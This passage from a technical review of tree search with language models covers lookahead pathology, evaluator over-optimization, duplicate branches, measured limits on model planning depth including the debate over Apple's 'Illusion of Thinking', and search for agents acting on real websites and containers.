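Ugadiarov and colleagues removed the method's parts one at a time to see which mattered, testing on GSM8K with 50 simulations, up to 24 candidates per state and a maximum depth of 16. The full method scored 60.1%. Restoring PUCT at the root lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7.

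The repair mostly helps people who would otherwise run too large a search. The best small-budget setting of the PUCT version scored 58.8% on GSM8K, about the same as the repaired version's average at the large budget. On the Game of 24 it scored 86.7%, higher than any setting of the repaired version. Picking the best of several settings overstates a method's performance, but a builder who had tuned the small search could have saved most of the tokens.

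### Deeper search and worse moves in games

Around 1980, researchers working on game programs found that deeper minimax search led to worse moves in some games, and they named this lookahead pathology. Minimax search assumes that each player always picks the move that is best for that player. The finding was a surprise because chess programs played better when they searched deeper.

*Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) compared two artificial games with the same rules. Two players take turns cutting a board into strips and keeping one, until only one square is left, which decides the winner. In one game, every square is a win or a loss at random, independently of the others. In the other, positions that share most of their history have similar strength, as in chess. The evaluator scored a position by the share of remaining squares that favoured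 the player. Nau simulated 3,200 games of each kind, with five choices per move and seven moves to play, and recorded how often the search preferred a winning move to a losing one.

| Levels searched | Independent squares | Related positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

In the first game, each extra level of search brought the result closer to the 50% that guessing would give. At six levels, the search reached positions one move from the end of the game, where the evaluator no longer caused wrong choices.

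Nau also proved that, under certain conditions, a deep search almost always gives every move the same top score, so the program has to choose at random. This happens when there are enough choices per move and the evaluator has some chance of giving any position its top score, with that chance depending only weakly on the scores of neighbouring positions. Nau also reports Judea Pearl's finding that, for one class of games, the evaluator's error must fall by more than half with every extra level to avoid pathology. The pathology disappeared when Pearl scattered early endings through the game, which may be one reason why chess escapes it.

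Nau, Luštrek and colleagues later found, in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), that pathology is worst when there are many choices per move, when neighbouring positions differ a lot in true value, and when the evaluator uses few distinct scores. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) explains that having few scores is harmful because minimax discards the highest and lowest values at each level, so only two may be left after a few levels.

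Monte Carlo search can fail in a similar way. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, built artificial games up to 50 moves deep, with known true values for every position. They varied the critical rate, the chance that a move other than the designated best one throws away a won position. At a critical rate of 1, increasing the search from 10 to 100,000 iterations led to worse first moves whatever the branching factor, evaluator or exploration constant. At 0.9, this happened mainly when the branching factor and exploration constant were high, and at 0.5 it almost never happened. In chess, 40 to 50% of the positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9.

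They also proved that the search can get worse even with a perfect evaluator. If the exploration constant is large enough, it spreads its visits evenly over the tree, and the average value below a winning move approaches the average below a losing one. The proof needs a very large constant, above 300 for a search of 100 nodes, but their experiments often showed the effect at much lower values.

### Whether the conditions hold for reasoning steps

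Nau's theorem about minimax doesn't carry over directly to reasoning, which has no opponent, but pathology can also occur without one. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) studies it in a single agent finding a route, and proposes choosing the lookahead depth separately for each situation.

The averaging problem also applies here. Suppose a search compares a solvable state with a dead end by expanding everything below each one and averaging the scores. The evaluator gives solvable states a score of 1 and dead ends a score of 0, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. From any solvable state, one step in five keeps the problem solvable.

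| Levels below each state | States averaged on each side | Solvable state has the higher average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 6 | 97% |
| 2 | 31 | 90% |
| 3 | 156 | 77% |

The scores of the hopeless descendants outweigh the few informative ones. If three in five steps were correct, the same search would become more accurate with each level. With a perfect evaluator and no opponent, the solvable state would always have the higher average, although the gap would shrink.

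So the danger should be greatest in tasks where most wrong steps are fatal, such as exact puzzles, and smaller in proofs or programs that allow many routes. It also increases when the evaluator can give only a few distinct scores, such as "sure", "maybe" and "impossible". Pathology is counteracted, at least in mathematics, because evaluators tend to be more reliable near the end of a solution, as Cinquin and colleagues found, so deeper scores are often better.

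Ugadiarov and colleagues compare their result to lookahead pathology, but the two mostly share only a symptom. Their search explored too little and concentrated its visits on a few branches, whereas Nguyen and Ramanujan's proof concerns a search that explores too evenly. More exploration should help in the first case and hurt in the second, so a builder needs to check the visit counts before changing the exploration constant.

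### High scores on wrong answers

Accuracy can also fall because a larger search is better at finding answers that the evaluator overrates. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) traces the evidence back to Gao and colleagues, who found in 2023 that when best-of-N used an imperfect reward model, true quality fell once N passed a critical value. Dalal and colleagues had found in 2021 that deeper search with a learned value function can lead to worse decisions in reinforcement learning.

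A wider beam can tolerate more overrated candidates at each level. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) proves that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the search has to get past the evaluator's errors at every step.

The evaluator's field of training affects how soon this happens. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) reports tests of beam search with k separate runs and k candidates per step. Beam search stayed competitive on MATH, the kind of problem the verifier was trained on. Accuracy started to fall at about k = 5 on olympiad problems, which were outside the verifier's field, and at about k = 3 for one version on science questions. A budget that is safe on one kind of problem may therefore be too large on another.

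To test for this, the builder can record the average score and accuracy of the returned answers at each search budget. If scores keep rising while accuracy stays flat or falls, the search is exploiting the evaluator. Rescoring the answers with an evaluator not used in the search also helps, because an answer that won through one evaluator's error will often get an ordinary score from another.

Accurate scores can also mislead a search if they measure the wrong thing. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a problem in which the score of a state is exactly the average reward of the model's own completions from it. A beam search still discards the best opening by the halfway point, even with a width that grows exponentially with the length of the solution. With 20 steps, a beam of 512 states isn't enough. This happens because an average can favour an opening with many mediocre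 endings over one with a rare excellent ending. If answers are only right or wrong, these exact scores are safe, because any state with a score above zero can still lead to a right answer.

### Repeated branches and a budget spent near the root

A tree with hundreds of states may contain only a few dozen distinct ideas. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, found that the number of near-copies per distinct step grew in proportion to the number of candidates, with steps such as "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7" becoming separate branches. Their best-first search also used about as many tokens on easy school maths problems as on hard ones, a sign that it was repeating work.

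One repair groups similar steps after each expansion and treats each group as one state. A small embedding model measures how similar the steps are. The tests used a tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GSM8K.

| Method | Accuracy | Generated tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 81.9% | 830 |
| Best-first search | 82.4% | 2,470 |
| Best-first search, duplicates merged | 83.6% | 880 |
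| Monte Carlo tree search | 83.8% | 10,700 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, duplicates merged | 84.5% | 3,030 |

Nearly two-thirds of the best-first search's tokens went to repetition. On the harder MATH problems, merging cut its token use from 6,510 to 2,890, while accuracy went from 38.2% to 38.0%.

The program could merge a right step with a wrong one that differs by a single digit. An off-the-shelf text model distinguished numbers poorly. Its similarity scores had a correlation of 0.46 with human judgements on GSM8K steps, and training on pairs of reasoning steps raised this to 0.88. On MATH steps, the trained model reached only 0.66.

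Wang and colleagues also found that their evaluator's scores varied widely between correct solutions to the same problem, particularly on hard problems. A best-first search then keeps jumping to whichever branch has just happened to score well, and may run out of budget with many branches unfinished. Training the evaluator on smoother targets and averaging two evaluators raised the merged best-first search from 83.6% to 85.2% without generating more tokens.

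Huang and colleagues also found near-identical branches outside school maths, on the StrategyQA questions, and with the larger Qwen3-32B. Similar steps at one level usually led to similar continuations below them, so a program can predict which branches will be redundant before generating them. With GPT-4o and beam search on the 2024 AIME, cutting such branches reduced the tokens per problem from 71,750 to 37,500, and accuracy stayed at 13.3%. Most of the tokens saved had not made the trees deeper. With Llama 3.1 8B and Monte Carlo search on the same exam, the average depth was 31.7 levels before the cuts and 32.4 after.

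Counting tokens by level shows whether a search is spending too much of its budget near the root. If most of the tokens go to the first two or three levels of a ten-step problem, most of the solution goes unchecked. Such a search improves very slowly with extra budget. When Xu and colleagues gave Monte Carlo search with Qwen3-14B three and a half times as many tokens as in the comparison described earlier, its average accuracy rose only from 38.7% to 41.2%, no better than beam search with less than a fifth of the tokens. More than doubling the beam search's tokens lowered its accuracy slightly, from 41.3% to 40.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the beam filling with minor variants and having no way to return to discarded alternatives.

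### A diagnostic routine

The signs narrow down the possibilities, and four experiments on the same 100 or so problems with known answers can usually distinguish between those that remain.

1. **Fix the tokens and vary the depth.** With 600 candidates per problem, a beam can score 120 on each of 5 levels, 60 on each of 10, or 30 on each of 20. After the last level, the model writes the rest of the solution in one pass. If accuracy peaks at 10 levels, the usable depth at this budget is about 10. If it hardly changes, the search has some other problem.
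2. **Swap in a perfect evaluator at the depth where accuracy falls.** The program scores each state by whether it is solvable, which it can establish as in the hit-rate test described earlier. This takes too much computation for normal use but is affordable on a test set. If accuracy recovers, the evaluator is the weak part.
3. **Swap in a perfect generator and keep the real evaluator.** At every solvable state, the program adds one correct next step to the candidates. For maths, the step can come from a reference solution, reworded by the generator so that the evaluator can't favour it for its style. If accuracy jumps, the search was failing for lack of good candidates. If the search still fails with both parts perfect, the selection rule, the depth limit or a bug is to blame.
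4. **Record the first wrong step.** For each failed problem, the program finds the first level after which the search held no solvable state, and the reason.

The reason for each failure suggests a different repair.

| What the log shows | What to change |
|---|---|
| No right candidate at that level | The generator, its prompt or the size of a thought |
| A right candidate that the search dropped | The evaluator or the width |
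| A solvable state still waiting when the tokens ran out | The selection rule, or the number of duplicates |
| A right finished answer that the program didn't return | The final choice between answers |

The level at which each search fails matters as well as the reason. If a ten-level search keeps a solvable state through each level 95% of the time, about five problems in a hundred should fail at the first level and three at the tenth. Losses spread across the levels like this come from depth, and fewer, longer steps or a wider beam may reduce them. If failures cluster at one level, the cause is probably a single hard step. A shallower tree won't help if that level is the first.

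Small differences between these runs can be due to chance. Because every run uses the same problems, the builder can compare two runs by counting only the problems that one solved and the other missed. Suppose a shallower search solves 12 problems that the deeper one missed and misses 5 that the deeper one solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about one time in seven, so it would be worth running more problems before changing the depth.

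## Checking how far the model itself can plan

A search can also fail because the model can't look far enough ahead, and in the logs this looks like a poor generator or evaluator. An evaluator depends on the model's lookahead, whether or not the model writes it out, and RAP also depends on the model to predict each new state. A reasoning model that searches in its own text, without an external tree, needs all of these abilities.

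The reported planning depths aren't comparable because researchers have used different tasks and units. Looking three moves ahead in a board game with dozens of legal moves may be harder than following twenty links through a small graph.

### Lookahead that the model writes down

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 language models play four-in-a-row against one another. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. Models have probably seen much less of this game than of chess in training, so they have less memorized play to draw on. The analysis covers the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release only summaries.

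GPT-5 converted each of 9,696 pieces of reasoning into a tree, with the first moves the player had considered at the top level, the opponent's replies below them, and so on. A person did the same for 140 of them. The two versions had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and were identical in 75%. Those that differed usually did so by a single node.

The models' average greatest depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves, counting both players' moves, with a mean of 1.78. An earlier study estimated that human players look 4 to 6 moves ahead, with better players looking further. The comparison is rough because the human figures were inferred from people's moves using a statistical model, while the language model figures are based only on what the models wrote.

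Models that wrote larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, won more at high reasoning effort than at medium effort, with nothing else changed. The gain seems to come from considering more first moves. In a regression on the number of first moves and the depth of the tree, the number of first moves predicted the win rate (p = 0.0025) but depth did not (p = 0.82). Because there were so few models and the two measures rose together, the regression could easily have missed a small effect of depth.

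Chen, Li and colleagues also tested whether the deeper parts of a tree affected the move the model chose. Suppose move A leads to a position that looks worth 0.8, but the model then writes down a reply that cuts it to 0.2. Move B looks worth 0.5 both before and after the best reply. A player who uses the whole tree picks B, while a myopic player, who judges only the position right after its own move, picks A.

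They fitted both rules to the models' actual moves, using the same formula to score positions. The myopic rule predicted the moves better for every model. It alone was right on 1,236 turns, while the whole-tree rule alone was right on 512. When they fitted a rule with an adjustable weight for deeper positions, the weight was near zero for every model. The earlier study had found that the rule with deeper search better predicted human players' moves.

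"Myopic" is a slightly misleading name, because the scoring formula counts lines of two and three that a player could still complete. A position where the opponent threatens to win on the next move therefore scores badly even without lookahead. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats also won more often.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

The fitted rules show only a correlation, so the researchers also edited the reasoning of three models. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, labelled each paragraph with the move it analysed and how far ahead the analysis went. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, had the original model choose a move from the shortened text, and counted how often the choice changed. Each cell gives the figures for the three models.

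| What they removed | From the chosen move's analysis | From the longest analysis of a rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and the whole analysis | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, with paragraphs on the immediate move put back | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, with deeper paragraphs also put back | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing only the final decision changed the move on at most 2.1% of turns. Deleting the analysis of the chosen move often led to a different move, so the models do rely on what they write. But the paragraphs about the immediate move were nearly enough to restore the original choice, and those about deeper moves added at most 2.1 points.

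The experiment probably understates the value of deeper lookahead. A paragraph about the immediate move may contain a verdict, such as "this move looks strong", that the model reached by working through the replies. Deleting the text about the replies then leaves the verdict in place. The result does show that the model no longer needs the deeper text when it chooses a move.

Chen, Li and colleagues suggest several reasons for the myopia. The network may be unable to pass values up a tree spread over thousands of words, or it may have learned simple tactics instead. Ignoring deep positions may also be sensible if the model often predicts them wrongly. In a tree search, an external program passes the values up, so the model doesn't have to. This is an advantage if the myopia also occurs outside this one game, which nobody has yet tested.

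### Planning without writing anything

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps a model can plan in a single forward pass. Their task uses a star graph, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central point. For example, one branch might run from the centre through a and b to c, and another through d and e to f. Given the links and the target f, the model must name the first point on the path from the centre to f, which is d.

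All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model can only succeed by tracing the connection, for example from f back to e and then to d. It has to answer without first reasoning in text. The depth is the number of points on each branch, three in this example.

During training, each model saw problems of only one depth and learned only from the correct first point. The table gives the greatest depth at which models did better than guessing.

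| Model | Depth |
|---|---|
| Small transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with worked examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Models trained to write out the steps | 20, the greatest tested |

Except in the last row, a model passed at a given depth if it beat guessing by a statistically clear margin for at least one number of branches, so GPT-5.4 may not solve seven-step problems reliably. The limit is on depth rather than graph size, since the fine-tuned models failed on a graph with two branches of six points (13 points in all) but easily solved larger, shallower graphs.

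A network can plan further ahead than it learns to by itself. Models trained on five-step problems went on to beat guessing at up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead because their training mixed short problems with long ones. The main obstacle seems to be discovering the method when the only feedback is whether the final answer is right. On problems deeper than they can manage, models often find the right branch but name the wrong point on it, which accounted for 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors.

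These depths matter for evaluators that judge a state immediately, including trained value models that output only a score. But most real tasks contain clues that star graphs deliberately leave out. In the chess endgames described earlier, Feng and colleagues' value model guided a search to depth 50 without writing anything, presumably because it had learned which positions tend to lead to wins. The depth limit should matter most where good and bad states look alike until someone works through the steps. Letting the evaluator write out its reasoning is safer in such tasks.

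### Keeping track of an exact state

A model that writes out every step can still lose track of the situation it is describing. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tests this with puzzles in which the model must turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. To get from C A B to A B C, for example, it swaps C with A and then C with B. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and ranges from 1 to 60. A checker applies the model's swaps and accepts any sequence that ends in the right order.

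An ordinary program solves these puzzles in under a tenth of a second, and the method is simple, so most of the difficulty is in remembering the current order. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30, and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. Guo and colleagues call the depth at which accuracy falls to 50% the deterministic horizon. It ranged from 19 to 31 swaps across twelve models.

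| Model | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 |
| o3-mini | 31 |

Their formula assumes that errors become more likely as the reasoning gets longer. The chance of an error at step d is

ε(d) = ε₀ + γ × d / L

where ε₀ is the basic error rate, γ sets how fast errors increase, and L is the number of steps over which the model can still make good use of what it wrote earlier. For GPT-4o, they use ε₀ = 0.02, γ = 0.15 and L = 150, so the error rate starts at about 2% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with every step. By step 22 it is 4.2%. The chance that all of the first d steps are right is then at most about

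exp(−ε₀ × d − γ × d² / 2L)

which gives 78% at depth 10, 50% at about depth 22 and 35% at depth 30. If the error rate stayed at 2%, the model would reach the 50% point at about 35 steps instead of 22. To have a 95% chance of a flawless solution, it would have to stop after two or three.

This is the earlier calculation of whether a search keeps a solvable state, except that q now falls as the text gets longer. A tree search can avoid some of this drop by giving the model a fresh copy of the current state at every node, as RAP does. If the error rate stayed at 2% per step, 20 steps would succeed 67% of the time, compared with the 55% the formula gives for one long text.

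### Why models lose track

Guo and colleagues blame the architecture. They say that as the text gets longer, the model's attention spreads more thinly over it, and the model gets worse at recovering the current state. They tried several remedies on puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps.

| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | 17% to 42% solved |
| Asking the model to reason for longer | 0.6 to 1.2 points higher |
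| Telling it the smallest number of swaps | 3.6 to 6.9 points higher |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions | 0.9 points higher |
| Letting the model call an exact solver | 76% to 94% solved |

The solver produces the whole answer, so the models' remaining errors came from calling it incorrectly or miscopying its output. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is the most a tool could add, since real tools seldom produce the whole answer. Giving a tool only the exact steps may help less, but the model still avoids the part it does worst.

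They acknowledge several other weaknesses. They fitted the formula to the same accuracy figures it appears to explain, and the data determine only the ratio of γ to L, so the value of 150 is an assumption. The spreading of attention accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors, and they didn't measure what causes the rest. Their theorem on how much information attention can carry sets a limit far above what these puzzles need. The formula describes flawless solutions, but a model can make a mistake and fix it before answering. The fine-tuning test used one small model, and the reasoning models ran at medium effort, so their horizons may be underestimated.

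The results also don't support the paper's stronger claim that extended reasoning causes the failures. Deeper puzzles need longer reasoning, so depth and reasoning length increase together. When the same models were prompted to reason for longer, their accuracy rose very slightly.

The horizon was similar on tasks closer to real work. GPT-4o reached 50% at 19 steps on software bugs that span several files and at 21 steps on database queries that join several tables. These figures are less certain because the steps in a bug fix are hard to count.

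### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al.), published by Apple in June 2025, reports the most widely debated test of this kind. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles of gradually increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

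Each model gave 25 answers per puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens allowed. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models while using fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both fell to nearly zero on large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Reasoning got longer as the puzzles grew, then shorter near the point of failure, although the models had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help with the disk or checker puzzles.

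Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, which makes a sudden fall in accuracy less surprising. The table shows the chance of solving the puzzle without a mistake if every move is equally likely to be right.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | below 0.01% | 36% |
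| 12 | 4,095 | below 0.01% | 2% |

A model with a steady 1% error rate would seem to collapse between five and eight disks, even though its reasoning hadn't changed. But a steady error rate doesn't explain all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, so the larger puzzle seems to have changed how the model worked.

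### The replies to Apple

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Lawsen meant it as a joke and said it was full of errors. But one of its objections was correct and important. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, and Apple had counted the models' failures on those puzzles against them.

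Lawsen also argued that models reached their output limit, or stopped to keep their answers short. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows twelve disks but not thirteen. The models failed well before that, so the limit can't be the reason, though some did write that they were stopping to avoid a long answer. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, in a small number of trials. That shows that they know the well-known method, but not whether they can follow it for hundreds of moves, because the computer running the program does that part.

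Apple's revised paper drops the Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and the River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. It also reports that the first wrong move came early, around move 40 with eight disks, which is hard to explain by a length limit. Random sampling of tokens wasn't the cause either. When DeepSeek-R1 always took the most likely token, it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18% under ordinary sampling.

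Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length explanation in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model, solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. Every answer was short, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth in legal moves that made no progress.

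On River Crossing, their results were the opposite of Apple's. When they used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved some with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four people. That takes nearly 200 crossings, but one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves few safe sequences of crossings. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the task also requires a real choice at each move.

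Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a language model without the code interpreter and other tools that ordinary chatbots have. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to measure reasoning, which a tool would have hidden. Chan's point is stronger for someone building a system, but the model's ability without tools still matters in a tree search, because evaluators usually judge partial solutions without them.

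### What newer models have changed

Accuracy still falls with puzzle size in the newest results. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and jumping checkers. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy often dropped by more than half beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Utsho and colleagues take a sudden drop as a sign that models match patterns instead of following a procedure, but a procedure with a small, steady error rate can produce the same drop, as the Hanoi arithmetic shows.

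*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar drop for GPT-5 on logic puzzles, with five examples of each puzzle at each of four difficulty levels. On ten of the puzzles, GPT-5 solved nearly every example at the easiest level, but on nine of those ten it solved none at the hardest. On five of those nine, it also wrote much less than at the level below, as the models Apple tested had done. In Dominosa, a puzzle about placing dominoes, it solved all five normal examples using about 40,000 tokens each, but none of the hard ones, on which it used about 22,000 each.

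GPT-5 solved none of the easy examples of Solo, one of the ten puzzles, writing about 800 tokens on each, yet it solved four of the five hard ones. A misread instruction or a wrongly formatted answer is a more likely cause than a limit on planning, so it is worth checking the answers themselves.

The number of steps models can plan without writing them down has grown slowly. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o managed four steps on the star graphs and GPT-5.4 managed five. The horizon on the swapping puzzles grew a little more, from 22 for GPT-4o to 27 for Claude Opus 4.5. But o3-mini, a smaller and older model, still has the longest horizon, so how a model reasons seems to matter as much as its size or age. The low River Crossing scores for large numbers of pairs no longer count, because those puzzles were impossible to solve.

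Several of the tests cover only older models. The four-in-a-row analysis covers models from 2025 or earlier, and it excludes the leading closed ones because their full reasoning isn't available. Nobody has repeated the swapping puzzles with reasoning models at high effort. The newest model whose planning depth these experiments measured is GPT-5.4, from March 2026. The figures 7 and 31 are therefore results for particular models on particular puzzles, and the strongest models of late 2026 will probably do better, by an unknown amount.

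Some newer work uses the puzzles only to test whether models can carry out a known method. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and jumping checkers in the prompt, and compares asking for many moves in one response with asking for one move at a time from the current state.

### Measuring it on a new task

Measuring the model on the task in question is better than using a depth from these studies. The measurement requires 50 problems at each of three or four depths and a program that computes the true state after every step.

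1. **Tracking.** Give the model a starting state and a list of moves, and ask for the final state. This separates keeping track from finding the moves, which the swapping puzzles mix together.
2. **Immediate judgement.** Show the model states at each distance from the end, half of them solvable, and ask for a one-word verdict with reasoning turned off. Guessing scores 50%.
3. **Written judgement.** Ask for the same verdicts with reasoning turned on, and record the tokens used.

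If, five steps from the end, the evaluator's immediate verdicts are right 55% of the time and verdicts given after written reasoning are right 90% of the time, the evaluator should write out its reasoning. If both are near 50%, the evaluator can't guide the search at that distance, and the program has to extend the states until the verdicts become reliable. If the model loses track of the state after ten moves, the program should store the state and update it wherever the rules allow. As in the earlier tests, a small gap on 50 problems may be chance.

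## Searching when actions have real effects

In almost every search described so far, a step is a piece of text, so the program can return to an earlier state by putting the old text back into the prompt. This doesn't work for an agent, a system in which a language model acts through a browser, a command line or a code editor. If the agent has deleted a file, removing the command from the prompt doesn't bring the file back. To try another branch, the program must restore the environment, meaning the website, files or running software that the action changed. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Reaching each state also takes time, because a page has to load or a test has to run.

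When actions have real effects, a search can try each action and then restore the earlier state. It can also have a model predict what each action would do, and carry out only the action with the best predicted outcome. Simulation is faster and safer, but the evaluator then has to judge predicted results instead of real ones.

### Getting back to an earlier state

The simplest way to restore a state is to save a copy, or snapshot, before acting. This is easy for a folder of files but harder for running software. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) examines Docker containers, the isolated environments in which coding agents commonly run. A tool for saving running containers exists, but it isn't guaranteed to preserve shared memory or the channels between processes. Background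 processes may also lose their links to the processes that started them.

Without snapshots, the program can reset the environment to its starting point and replay the actions that led to the state. With three choices per state and four levels, a tree has 120 states below the root. Visiting each one by resetting and replaying takes 426 actions in total, compared with 120 if the program can restore the parent state directly. Replaying may mean recompiling the software or rerunning its tests each time. It can also lead to a different state, since the outcome of a command may depend on the clock, the order in which processes run, or an outside service. This becomes more likely as the path gets longer.

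### Trying real actions on websites

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) ran a best-first search on working copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites that could be reset at will. At each state, GPT-4o wrote 20 suggestions for the next action, and the program kept the five most frequent. GPT-4o also judged from screenshots of the path so far whether the task was complete (1), on track (0.5) or failing (0), and the program averaged 20 of these scores. To save resets, the program queued each new state with its parent's score until it visited that state. After visiting at most 20 states, the program carried out the best path it had found.

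The search raised success from 18.9% to 26.4% on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, where an agent has to understand images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of WebArena. Some agents without search did much better on WebArena, up to 45.7%, using website-specific instructions or better-prepared page descriptions.

Koh and colleagues varied the size of the tree on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, always with a limit of 20 visited states.

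| Depth | Three candidate actions | Five candidate actions |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 32.0% |
| 2 | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| 3 | not tested | 35.5% |
| 5 | not tested | 37.0% |

With five candidates, the first level added 7.5 points, the second added three, and the next three together added two points (four tasks). The experiment can't show what a fully explored deep tree would achieve, because even a complete two-level tree with five candidates per state has 31 states.

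The number of verdicts mattered more than the last few levels of the search. With one verdict per state instead of 20, success fell from 37.0% to 28.5%. When the program used the benchmark's own success test as its evaluator, it solved 43.5% of tasks, so the remaining failures had other causes, such as missing candidates, the 20-state budget or the limit of five actions. Search raised success from 12.7% to 22.2% on tasks that take a person four to nine actions, but only from 10.2% to 14.9% on hard tasks, which take ten or more. The five-action limit probably explains the smaller gain on hard tasks.

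Koh and colleagues also tried best-of-N, using the same evaluator to choose between complete attempts. The success rate levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. This method is riskier outside a test site because every attempt runs to the end before the evaluator scores it.

### Language Agent Tree Search

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) runs Monte Carlo tree search as RAP does, but carries out each action and gives the evaluator the real result. When an attempt fails, the model also writes a note on what went wrong, which the program adds to later prompts. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tests LATS with GPT-3.5 on three kinds of task. In the table, the ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and acting along a single path, and the Reflexion agent retries the task with notes on its earlier failures.

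| Method | Questions answered | Programs correct | Shopping tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 32% | 56.9% | 28% |
| ReAct, best of several attempts | 38% | not reported | 32% |
| Reflexion | 51% | 68.1% | 35% |
| LATS | 63% | 83.8% | 38% |

The questions came from HotPotQA and required facts from at least two Wikipedia pages. The agent got feedback from the environment on whether each answer was right, which it would not have in ordinary use. This feedback helped every method that tried each question repeatedly, but LATS made the best use of it. ReAct answered only 42% of the questions correctly with 250 independent attempts at each. LATS also depended heavily on the model's scores, and its accuracy fell to 37% without them.

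On programming problems, LATS searches over whole programs, as AB-MCTS does, using feedback from tests that the model writes itself. Each program runs separately, so the search doesn't need to restore an earlier state. With GPT-4, LATS solved 92.7% of the 164 HumanEval problems, compared with 91.0% for Reflexion, a difference of three problems.

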